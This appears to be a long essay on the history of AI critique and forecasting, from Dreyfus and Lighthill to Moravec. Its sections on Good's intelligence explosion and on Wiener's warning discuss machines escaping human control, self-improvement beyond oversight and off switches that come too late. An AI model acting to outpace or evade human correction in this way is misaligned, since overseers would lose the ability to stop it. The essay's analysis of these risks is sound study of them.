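Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud as they worked on problems, and compared the transcripts with the steps their programs took. In one chess transcript, the player first notices that his opponent's rook is undefended. He then works through what would happen if he pushed a pawn, the bishop retreated, he gave check with his queen, and so on. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out", and agreed that a computer could do it. He called noticing the rook "zeroing in". The player had not checked every piece in turn until he came to the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move.

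Simon believed that chess masters had excellent heuristics and applied them unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, a master ever switched to searching consciously. If his unconscious search was fast and accurate, it could have continued until the best move occurred to him, and if it was poor, he gained nothing by doing the same thing slowly and consciously.

Dreyfus's second alternative is weaker than he thought, because it makes sense to draw up a shortlist with a quick, rough search and then check it with a slow, careful one. But he also had his own explanation, which he called fringe consciousness. People are dimly aware of many things they aren't attending to, as when they notice a clock only because it has stopped ticking. In chess, cues from all over the board make one area look promising or dangerous without the player considering them one at a time.

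Dreyfus thought that a chess master examines fewer than 100 positions, while a machine can examine thousands, because the master already sees which ones matter. On this account, the small search is a sign of strength, and the machine needs its speed to make up for lacking that ability. This reverses the usual comparison, in which human thinking seems slow and limited because people examine fewer positions.

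### Telling the essential from the accidental

The second ability concerned problem solving. Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon compared its steps with the remarks of a person solving the same logic problem, and reported five discrepancies. In one, the person applied two forms of a rule at once, while the program needed a separate cycle for each. In another, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to that.

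Newell and Simon treated these discrepancies as gaps to fill with more programming. Dreyfus thought they were evidence of a different kind of thinking, in which the person grasped the structure of the problem before searching for a solution. He found support in a later program that planned by first solving a simplified version of a problem, ignoring small changes such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The programmers, rather than the program, had decided which changes were small. Before they began to describe the program, they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones, and Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

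### Living with ambiguity

The third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure immediately because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the same choice. He thought giving the machine a universal encyclopaedia wouldn't help, because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite.

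Dreyfus added that people don't remove all the ambiguity from a sentence. "Stand near me" might mean "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, but not to a child in a crowd. The phrase is still vague in both cases, but it is precise enough for the purpose.

Recognising a pattern could require all three abilities. A person can see that an unfamiliar painting is by Cézanne without being able to list the features that all Cézannes share. Dreyfus contrasted this with patients whose brain injuries forced them to recognise a triangle by counting its sides. They could classify simple shapes, much as a computer did, but could not cope with everyday life.

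### The methods and the machine

Dreyfus criticised both the programming methods of his time and digital computers themselves, but he was more cautious about the methods. He accepted that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would go, though he suspected the limit was near. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics and chemistry of a brain, but dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

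His case against digital computers was that they handle only separate, unambiguous pieces of data, while everyday life doesn't come in that form. He gave three reasons why this would always defeat them:

- The list of facts that might matter has no end. A machine betting on horses can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but a race may turn on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod. If the machine checks every such possibility it will never finish, and if it leaves some out it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.
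- A program that plans must already know which operations are essential. If a second program has to work that out, a third must do the same for the second, and so on without end. People escape this because they can start from a vague feeling that something is wrong and find out what they need as they go.
- The meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the meanings of the others. A machine that allows no vagueness would have to settle every word before it could settle any of them.

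Dreyfus's argument about horses proves less than he wanted. Most bettors know nothing about a horse's allergies either, and he conceded that a machine using only the standard facts might beat the average handicapper. A machine can miss things a person would catch and still judge better overall.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said what digital computers could achieve in each.

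| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Learning nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Programmable | Computers do this easily |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses; draughts; reading a typed page | Programmable | Computers do this easily |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess; go; proofs in harder mathematics | Programmable to a small extent only | Programs beat the best players at chess and go, and have proved theorems that people had not |
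| Non-formal tasks | Riddles; translating a natural language; recognising varied and distorted patterns | Beyond any digital computer | Programs on digital computers do all of these, often well, though they make mistakes |

### Shannon's different kind of computer

Dreyfus expected intelligent machines to be non-digital eventually. He thought that only Claude Shannon had understood the problem, and quoted Shannon's remarks from the 1961 panel where Shannon sided with John Pierce. Shannon said that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer from any that existed then. He had a feeling that its individual components would not carry out "simple, easily described functions". He wondered whether anyone could design a computer that worked naturally with patterns, concepts and vague similarities, instead of performing sequential operations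 on ten-digit numbers.

Shannon was more tentative than Dreyfus's use of his remarks suggests. He said such tasks "may require" a new type of computer, and he was discussing which machines would be efficient, not what is possible. His description of how the parts would be organised also proved better than Dreyfus's conclusion about what the machine would be made of.

### The answers to Dreyfus

Brey reports that Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously. Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, subtitled his long reply "A Budget of Fallacies".

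Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He complained that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early experiments and wrote as if nothing had happened in computer chess since the child's victory in 1960. In 1967, while Papert's paper was in press, Dreyfus himself lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt and his colleagues wrote at MIT. Dreyfus had written two years earlier that no program could play even amateur chess. His defeat showed that this claim was out of date and damaged his evidence for stagnation, but it did not show that he was wrong about translation or about how chess masters think.

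Papert also objected that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade. He argued that even if those machines had failed for lack of capacity, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. He turned out to be right, since the systems that now translate well need far more computing power than anyone had in 1965.

Papert wrote that Dreyfus often considered only the most obvious way for a program to do a task, and declared the task impossible when that way looked hopeless. Papert's example was looking up an item in a long list. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer had to read the items one by one. But if a list of a million names is in alphabetical order, a program can check the name in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat. This takes about 20 checks, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

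Papert also distrusted arguments based on what thinking feels like. A clear blue sky looks smooth, although the retina registers it with a mosaic of separate cells. In the same way, a player's feeling that he simply sees the weak rook does not reveal what his brain is doing or how an engineer must build a chess machine. This is a good reply to part of Dreyfus's case, but it doesn't explain why Newell and Simon's programs took different steps from the people they were meant to simulate.

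### What neural networks changed

In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided the field into two schools. One used computers to manipulate symbols, relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other tried to simulate the interactions of neurons, relied on statistics and took learning as its model. Nearly all the programs that Hubert attacked in 1965 belonged to the first school, while the most successful systems of recent years have come from the second.

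An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighting some more than others, and passes on a result. During training, a program adjusts these weights little by little so that the network's answers improve. No programmer lists the features that make a face or a Cézanne. The network stores what it has learned across millions or billions of weights, and few of its units have a function that anyone can describe simply. This is close to the organisation that Shannon imagined.

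Neural networks also have much of what Dreyfus thought was missing. Many faint cues can influence a network's answer at the same time, without any rule that names them. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and every layer adjusts that list based on the other words available to it. When the surrounding text mentions toy boxes and small children, the numbers for "pen" shift towards the meaning "enclosure". The model refines these lists gradually, so it doesn't need to settle the meaning of every other word before it can start interpreting one. Current language models routinely interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly.

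Even zeroing in has a counterpart in AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind released in 2017. It uses a neural network to estimate which moves are promising, then counts out their consequences. It beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. This is good evidence that a small, well-chosen search can be a strength, as Dreyfus said of human masters.

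But these networks run on digital computers. Each weight is a definite number and every calculation consists of discrete steps, so the claim that no digital computer could ever do such things was wrong. The programs of Dreyfus's day handled explicit facts and rules, and from this he inferred a limit on any machine that handles explicit data. The argument fails because a machine can process explicit numbers without having an explicit rule for each thing it recognises.

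Dreyfus was also wrong about chess. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines couldn't, because any heuristic discards some good moves. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching through possible moves, and later programs became too strong for any human to beat.

Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his time. Researchers did not achieve good translation or reliable face recognition by adding more rules and heuristics to the programs of 1965. Dreyfus also quoted with approval Bar-Hillel's view that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn in a sophisticated sense. But neural networks are older than the Logic Theorist, and the Dartmouth proposal listed them among its topics, so the claim that the early work was no start at all can hold only if neural networks are excluded.

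### Lighthill's survey

The next major attack came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI and asked him for an independent opinion. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with several responses in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

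Lighthill approved of advanced automation and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much more critical of the general research meant to link the two, which he called "building robots". Some respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He compared these hopes with the progress of the previous twenty-five years and found little to support them.

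He thought the main general cause was the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Researchers wanted a machine that could store a large body of knowledge and organise it for itself. But the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows explosively as more are added. Ten facts can form 1,023 groups, and twenty can form 1,048,575. A method that works on a small problem can therefore fail on a large one.

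Lighthill argued that programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when people put a great deal of their own knowledge into them. The best chess programs of 1972 played at the level of an experienced amateur in an English county club, and they judged positions by a formula that human players had devised. The intelligence came from people, and the machine added speed and reliability. Dreyfus had said much the same about the list of essential operations.

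Lighthill did admire one recent program, Terry Winograd's, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table and carry out instructions to move them. He thought it succeeded because it stored very detailed knowledge of a very small world, and that the combinatorial explosion would defeat any attempt to extend it to a much larger one.

### The replies to Lighthill

McCarthy (1973) had drafted a review of Lighthill's survey by December of that year. In the finished version, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics existed to reduce it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics for proving theorems. He also thought Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific work, which was to study how to represent information and solve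 problems, whether in animals or machines.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland and Donald Michie, the founder of AI research at Edinburgh, made similar complaints in their responses. Michie thought that AI researchers built robots to test a still primitive theory of intelligence, just as engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics. He noted that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions.

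Michie also listed techniques for cutting down a search. One of them, alpha-beta pruning, stops examining a move as soon as the program finds a reply that makes it worse than another move already considered. The program still chooses the same move as it would after a full search. If it tries the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning cuts the six-turn chess search with 35 moves a turn from about 1.8 billion final positions to 85,749, or 2 × 35³ − 1. In that case, the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same effort. Michie could point to these techniques to answer the claim that researchers had ignored the exponential growth in positions, but nobody had eliminated that growth.

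Both sides made mistakes about chess. McCarthy bet £250 that a program would beat the Scottish master David Levy by 1978, and he lost when Levy beat that year's strongest program. McCarthy also expected that programs would need to recognise general patterns on the board to play at master level, but they reached that level in the 1980s largely through faster and deeper search.

Lighthill's own forecasts had mixed results. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would develop a highly general system that could handle a large body of knowledge and learn for itself, and nobody did. But he also wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters appeared completely out of reach, and by the 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

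McCarthy complained that too many AI researchers programmed a computer to do something new and announced the result without explaining what made it work. He also wished that people who invented general schemes for intelligence would express their hopes more cautiously. He judged the field "only moderately successful" and thought this was perhaps to be expected given how hard the problem was.

### Expert systems and the fear of winter

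The survey badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, and the damage lasted almost a decade. After a meeting in September 1982, the council again supported a major programme, under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems".

Most of the money in the 1980s boom went into expert systems, whose name reflected a more modest aim. These programs apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules gathered from specialists in one field. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation checked customers' orders for computers and worked out which parts each machine needed. It didn't have to understand a story about a toy box. Expert systems avoided the combinatorial explosion by staying within a small subject and relying on knowledge that people had supplied, which was where Lighthill had said that programs succeeded. One of his favourable examples, DENDRAL, was an early expert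 system that inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

Some ambitions remained large. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason and converse, and the American military funded work on self-driving vehicles. Researchers who remembered the 1970s were uneasy. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether expectations had again risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big government projects failed within five years, the new companies collapsed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to keep their funding. He said some people called this an "AI winter". The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its larger goals.

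## The view that machines would be strong where people are weak

The critics asked whether a program could do what people do well. Other scientists started from what people do badly and compared people with machines one ability at a time. They agreed that machines were already faster and more exact than people, and did not get tired or bored. Machines would therefore not have to think as people do, because they could begin with the work that suits the human brain least. The scientists disagreed about what would happen after that.

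### The Fitts list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues wrote a report on how to divide the work of air traffic control between controllers and equipment. It contains eleven statements about which tasks people do better and which machines do better. Engineers now call these statements the Fitts list.

| People surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines surpass people in |
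|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
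| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Handling highly complex operations, with many different things going on at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The right-hand column is also a list of human weaknesses. People react slowly, make slips in routine work, can't forget a number on purpose, are bad at calculating and attend to one thing at a time. An engineer who trusted the list would give the repetitive checks to the machine and leave the unusual cases to the controller.

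Fitts and his colleagues limited their claims to "present-day machines". In 2015, *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* reported what 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries thought of the same eleven statements. The respondents believed that machines had overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the list's six human strengths. These are opinions rather than measurements, and the 1951 group had already foreseen some of the changes. But the list gives no reasons for its entries, so it can't help predict which one will change next.

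### Neurons and vacuum tubes

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the first stored-program computers, did look for reasons. He was writing a set of lectures on the computer and the brain when he died in 1957, and his publisher brought out the unfinished text the next year. He compared nerve cells, or neurons, with the vacuum tubes and transistors in the computers of his time. His figures were rough:

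| | Neuron | Computer component | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one action | About 10⁻² seconds, including recovery | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | Machine, by 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| Precision of a number | Two or three decimal digits | Ten to twelve decimal digits | Machine |
| Power used | About 10⁻⁹ watts | About 0.1 watts for a transistor, 5 to 10 for a tube | Brain, by at least 100 million times |
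| Number of active parts | About 10 billion | 3,000 to 30,000 in a large machine | Brain, by at least 300,000 times |

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, made a similar comparison and estimated that vacuum tubes were about a thousand times faster than neurons. He also estimated that a computer with as many tubes as a person has neurons would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had no more relays than a flatworm has neurons.

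Von Neumann explained why the two kinds of machine differ in precision as well as speed. Engineers rarely know their data to better than three or four digits or need a more exact answer, yet they had found that they needed computers accurate to ten or twelve digits. A computer breaks a problem into a very long chain of additions and multiplications, and later steps can magnify the errors in earlier ones. If each step increases an error by only 5 per cent, 425 steps multiply it by about a billion (1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 10⁹), enough to carry an error from the twelfth digit to the third.

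A neuron signals a quantity by how often it fires, which limits it to two or three digits of precision, so a brain that worked through chains of hundreds of steps would end up with nonsense. It would also be too slow, because at a hundred steps a second, a person who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about fifty steps in a row. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) summarises von Neumann's reasoning by saying that a computer that worked one step at a time with components as slow as neurons would take eons over calculations that the brain does routinely. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must use short chains and run a great many of them at the same time.

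This helps explain several entries on the Fitts list. People are bad at long, exact calculations because the brain isn't organised for them. They are good at perceiving patterns, which can be done with many rough calculations at once. The last machine strength on the list is doing many things at once, which von Neumann attributed to the brain, but Fitts was referring to separate tasks and von Neumann to operations inside the brain. A controller can follow only one conversation at a time, even though billions of her neurons are working together.

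### Clinicians and formulas

Speed and precision matter little in most professional work, where people are paid for their judgement, which Fitts had listed as a human strength. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published the first thorough examination of whether it was one. He asked whether an expert who weighs facts about a patient, student or prisoner in his head predicts better than a fixed formula applied to facts about the same person.

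The formulas were simple enough for a clerk to work out by hand. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which Illinois prisoners would break parole by checking 21 facts about each man and adding a point for every favourable one. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared experts with such methods. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

In 2000 William Grove and his colleagues confirmed this on a much larger scale. They combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how they analysed the results, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when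 they had interviewed the person.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. An expert who sees the same file twice may reach two different conclusions, while a formula always gives the same result. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality questionnaire. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's decisions. Most of the formulas diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the clinicians' policies consistently.

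Experts also make too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Meehl agreed that some exceptions are justified. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. But experts seem to see such exceptions far more often than they occur.

Meehl's finding is the best early evidence that machines can do well where people are weak, because it concerned a skill that people took pride in and the machine needed hardly any intelligence. But the formula took over only one step. People still decided which facts to collect, observed the patients and recorded how earlier cases had turned out. Dreyfus and Lighthill both complained that people supplied the insight in programs that seemed intelligent, and their complaint also applies here. A 10 per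 cent improvement is also modest, and it depends on having many similar cases with known outcomes.

### Licklider's working day

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) looked for human weaknesses by studying how he spent his own working time. He could find no study that timed the mental work of a scientist, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he considered work. He soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records, so he gave up the detailed version of the plan.

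He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He searched for information, calculated, and plotted graphs or taught an assistant to plot them. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would involve.

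Licklider studied only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical. If the 85 per cent figure is roughly right, a computer that did the preparatory work ten times faster would cut a 100-hour task to about 23.5 hours, and Licklider would get through about 4.3 times as much work. An infinitely fast computer would still leave him with the other 15 hours, so he could get through at most about 6.7 times as much.

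His own inventory resembled von Neumann's. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many channels working in parallel, while computers were very fast and very accurate but did only one or a few elementary operations at a time. People can change their plans when something unexpected happens, but computers had to follow a procedure worked out beforehand. People also give one another goals, such as getting from Boston to Los Angeles, without completely specifying the route, whereas computers of the time needed to be told every step.

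Licklider therefore proposed dividing the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, ask the questions, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely events, since each kind may be too rare to program for, even though there are so many kinds that one of them happens fairly often. Computers would find and convert data, draw graphs, run simulations and test the hypotheses. They would also help recognise patterns and what is relevant, though he expected people to be clearly better at both.

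Licklider didn't expect this partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines alone would probably do most thinking in the distant future, and said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also reads the partnership as a stage on the way to full automation, one that may last long enough to be worth planning for.

Licklider's proposal described the next few decades very well. He imagined "thinking centers" that combined a library with a computer, linked to one another and to their users by communication lines. People now use spreadsheets and search engines for most of his clerical 85 per cent. He was less accurate about who would want to use computers, since he thought a company president would be interested in working directly with one only as a hobby.

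### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) accepted the same list of human and machine strengths, and agreed with Licklider that close teamwork between people and computers would probably produce the best intellectual work for some time. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain, but the brain had the advantage that its five billion or so cortical neurons worked in parallel. He thought that a single machine would probably need both speed and parallelism, and suggested giving its artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters so that they could connect without wires.

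Memory was another example. Good estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer could already store that many. But people were almost magically good at recalling the right statement at the right moment, so he wanted machines to copy human recall and keep their own storage. A machine with the strengths in both columns of the Fitts list would not need a human partner. Licklider's limit of 6.7 would then disappear, because the machine would also do the other 15 per cent.

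Good's argument about what would follow takes only a few lines. Written out, it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. People will be able to build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine will be better than any person at designing machines.
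4. It will use this ability to design a better machine than itself, that machine will design a better one still, and the improvements will continue without shrinking or slowing down too much.
5. Therefore machine intelligence will increase explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument is about performance, so showing that machines can't have experiences would not refute any of its three premises. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine doesn't have to be conscious to reshape the world intelligently, just as a chess program doesn't have to be conscious to win.

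Good supported the first premise with a guess about cost. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine could be built, it was fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. The estimate is weak, and he didn't say where the figure came from, but he needed only to show that an ultraintelligent machine was possible, since it would be worth building at many times the price.

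Premise 4 is weaker, and Good didn't state it separately. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better ones. The first improvement is plausible, because if people can design an ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on their work. Later improvements depend on whether the help from each gain in ability outweighs the increased difficulty of the remaining problems.

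A simple model shows how much a machine's growth in ability depends on how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Let I be the machine's ability, starting at 1, and suppose it grows at the rate dI/dt = Iʳ, where t is time and r measures the strength of this effect.

- If r = ½, then I = (1 + t/2)². After 10 units of time the machine is 36 times as able as it was at the start, and its rate of growth in percentage terms is falling.
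- If r = 1, then I = eᵗ. Growth is exponential, and after 10 units the machine is about 22,000 times as able.
- If r = 2, then I = 1/(1 − t). Ability goes to infinity at t = 1, which can't happen literally but is the pattern that the word "explosion" suggests.

Good's premises don't fix the value of r. Designers also have to build things and test them, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster can't make a factory or an experiment run a thousand times faster. Evidence from computer chips also suggests that improvements get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An explosion is still possible, because machines that design machines might increase the supply of research faster than its difficulty grows. But whether it happens depends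 on facts about engineering, and Good was wrong to treat it as certain once the first machine existed.

His dates for the ultraintelligent machine were much too early, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It depends more on a condition that people often leave out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Otherwise it would not be the last invention people need to make. In a 1959 lecture that Stafforini quotes, Good had said that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

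Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with John Maynard Keynes, whose work an economist had valued at £100,000 million or more to the world. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". If the value were certainly positive, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending £100 million, but the possibility of an equally large loss is a reason to hold back.

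### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, doubted that people could keep fast machines under control. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) required only that machines be faster than people, a difference that appears in all the inventories. It didn't assume that machines would also be more intelligent.

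His main example was a machine that learned to play draughts. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener later identified its programmer as Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each possible move on factors such as how many pieces it would have left and how freely they could move. At first, people chose the weight of each factor. The program then reviewed past games and changed the weights to match those that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat Samuel.

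Wiener argued in roughly these steps:

1. People can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but they may need longer to understand what it is doing than it needs to do it.
2. To prevent harm, people have to recognise that something is going wrong while they can still stop it.
3. If a machine acts too fast for them and its actions can't be undone, their criticism will come too late.
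4. They must therefore make sure before they start it that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operator may not know in time that he should use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his legs. A factory owner who tells an automatic plant to make as many bottles as possible may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroys the nation, if the rules didn't count survival.

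Samuel answered in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (*Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Today in Science History). Apart from occasional malfunctions, he wrote, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. This was a common view at the time. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it.

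Samuel was right that his draughts program's goal came from him. It tried to win because he had written it to, and it couldn't have decided to do anything else. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Samuel also conceded most of what Wiener's argument needed when he wrote of subsidiary intentions, because a person can specify a rule for deriving them without knowing what the rule will produce. Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, and the resulting program beat him.

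His reply works better against another of Wiener's arguments. Wiener wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence don't go together, citing the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. Because a program, unlike a Greek slave, starts with no wishes of its own, the comparison gives no reason to think that a machine will acquire purposes opposed to its owner's simply by becoming more intelligent.

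Samuel hadn't changed his mind twenty years later. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and said that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener had traced the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The two men disagreed less than Samuel thought, since a badly chosen purpose is a human shortcoming. The lack of a disaster by 1981 was also weak evidence against Wiener's fears, because few computers then could take important actions without a person in between.

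Financial markets later provided a good test. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders. The program had no will and followed its instructions, as Samuel would have expected, but the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, before its staff worked out what was wrong. Stock exchanges also use automatic rules that halt trading when a price moves too far too quickly. These rules work faster than any person can, so speed alone doesn't put a machine beyond control. Wiener's argument holds where nobody has foreseen the kind of failure well enough to build an automatic check for it, and where the damage can't be reversed.

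### Moravec's paradox

The inventories recorded what people and machines were good at, and von Neumann gave a reason based on how the brain works. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a historical reason in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1979, a robot cart he had programmed at Stanford took about five hours to cross a room with chairs in it, although computers could already beat most people at chess.

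Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution:

1. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. Natural selection has therefore made human perception and movement extremely good.
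2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it.
3. A skill that has improved for a long time feels effortless and is hard to copy. A new skill feels difficult because people do it clumsily, so a machine can match them without being very good at it.
4. Machines should therefore overtake people in abstract reasoning first, and in perception and movement last.

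On this account, arithmetic and chess seem like great intellectual feats mainly because people are bad at them. The argument also implies that machines will do the work of accountants and mathematicians before that of gardeners and nurses, who rely much more on old skills.

Simon had expected something similar in 1960, when he listed work in rough surroundings among the jobs where people would keep their greatest advantage. Others had expected the reverse. Samuel said that Wiener and most people in the early 1950s foresaw an automatic factory but didn't realise how much even the most menial factory job depends on vision. Wiener also doubted that machines would soon replace file clerks and librarians. By 1981, computers had done far more for storing and processing information than for factory work.

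This history matters because the main objection to Moravec's paradox is that people chose the examples after they knew the results. By 1988, everyone knew that computers could play chess and that robots bumped into chairs. Tasks can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, which gives four combinations:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for machines in 1988** | Playing noughts and crosses | Multiplying ten-digit numbers |
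| **Hard for machines in 1988** | Crossing a cluttered room | Translating a poem; predicting earthquakes |

Moravec's paradox describes tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, and the reverse. These cases get attention because they are surprising. Tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting earthquakes, get little attention. To find out whether tasks that are hard for people really tend to be easy for machines, someone would have to list tasks without knowing how machines do on them, and then count how many fit the pattern. The wrong guesses about factories and clerks are better evidence than Moravec's own examples because people made them in advance, but there are only a few of them.

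The earthquake example also shows a gap in the third step. People may do a task poorly because evolution hasn't had time to improve their performance, or because the task is very hard for any person or machine. Only the first explanation implies that the task would be easy for a machine.

The age of a skill also does not always predict how hard it is for machines. Simple animals have been moving towards light for hundreds of millions of years, yet in the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that did so with two vacuum tubes each. Translation is very recent by evolutionary standards, but machines were still bad at it in 1988.

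These cases are better explained by whether people could reduce a task to explicit rules. Machines succeeded early at tasks where people could, such as arithmetic, logic and chess, and failed at tasks that people do without being able to say how. Most old skills are of the second kind, so this explanation and Moravec's usually lead to the same prediction. The predictions differ for recent skills that nobody can fully put into rules, such as translating or writing a persuasive letter. Moravec's argument implies that machines would succeed at these early. The explanation based on rules implies that these skills would stay difficult for as long as programmers had to write the rules themselves, and might become much easier once machines could learn from examples.

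## The view that any intelligence has weaknesses

Most of the people who listed human weaknesses expected machines to be free of them, but Turing thought an intelligent machine would make mistakes too. In February 1947 he lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he had designed. He ended with a plea for "fair play" for machines that get things wrong.

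### Turing on infallibility

Turing was answering an objection based on his own proof that no program can tell, for every formula of standard logic, whether it has a proof. A machine built for this job must therefore sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to settle any formula eventually, so she can do something that no machine can.

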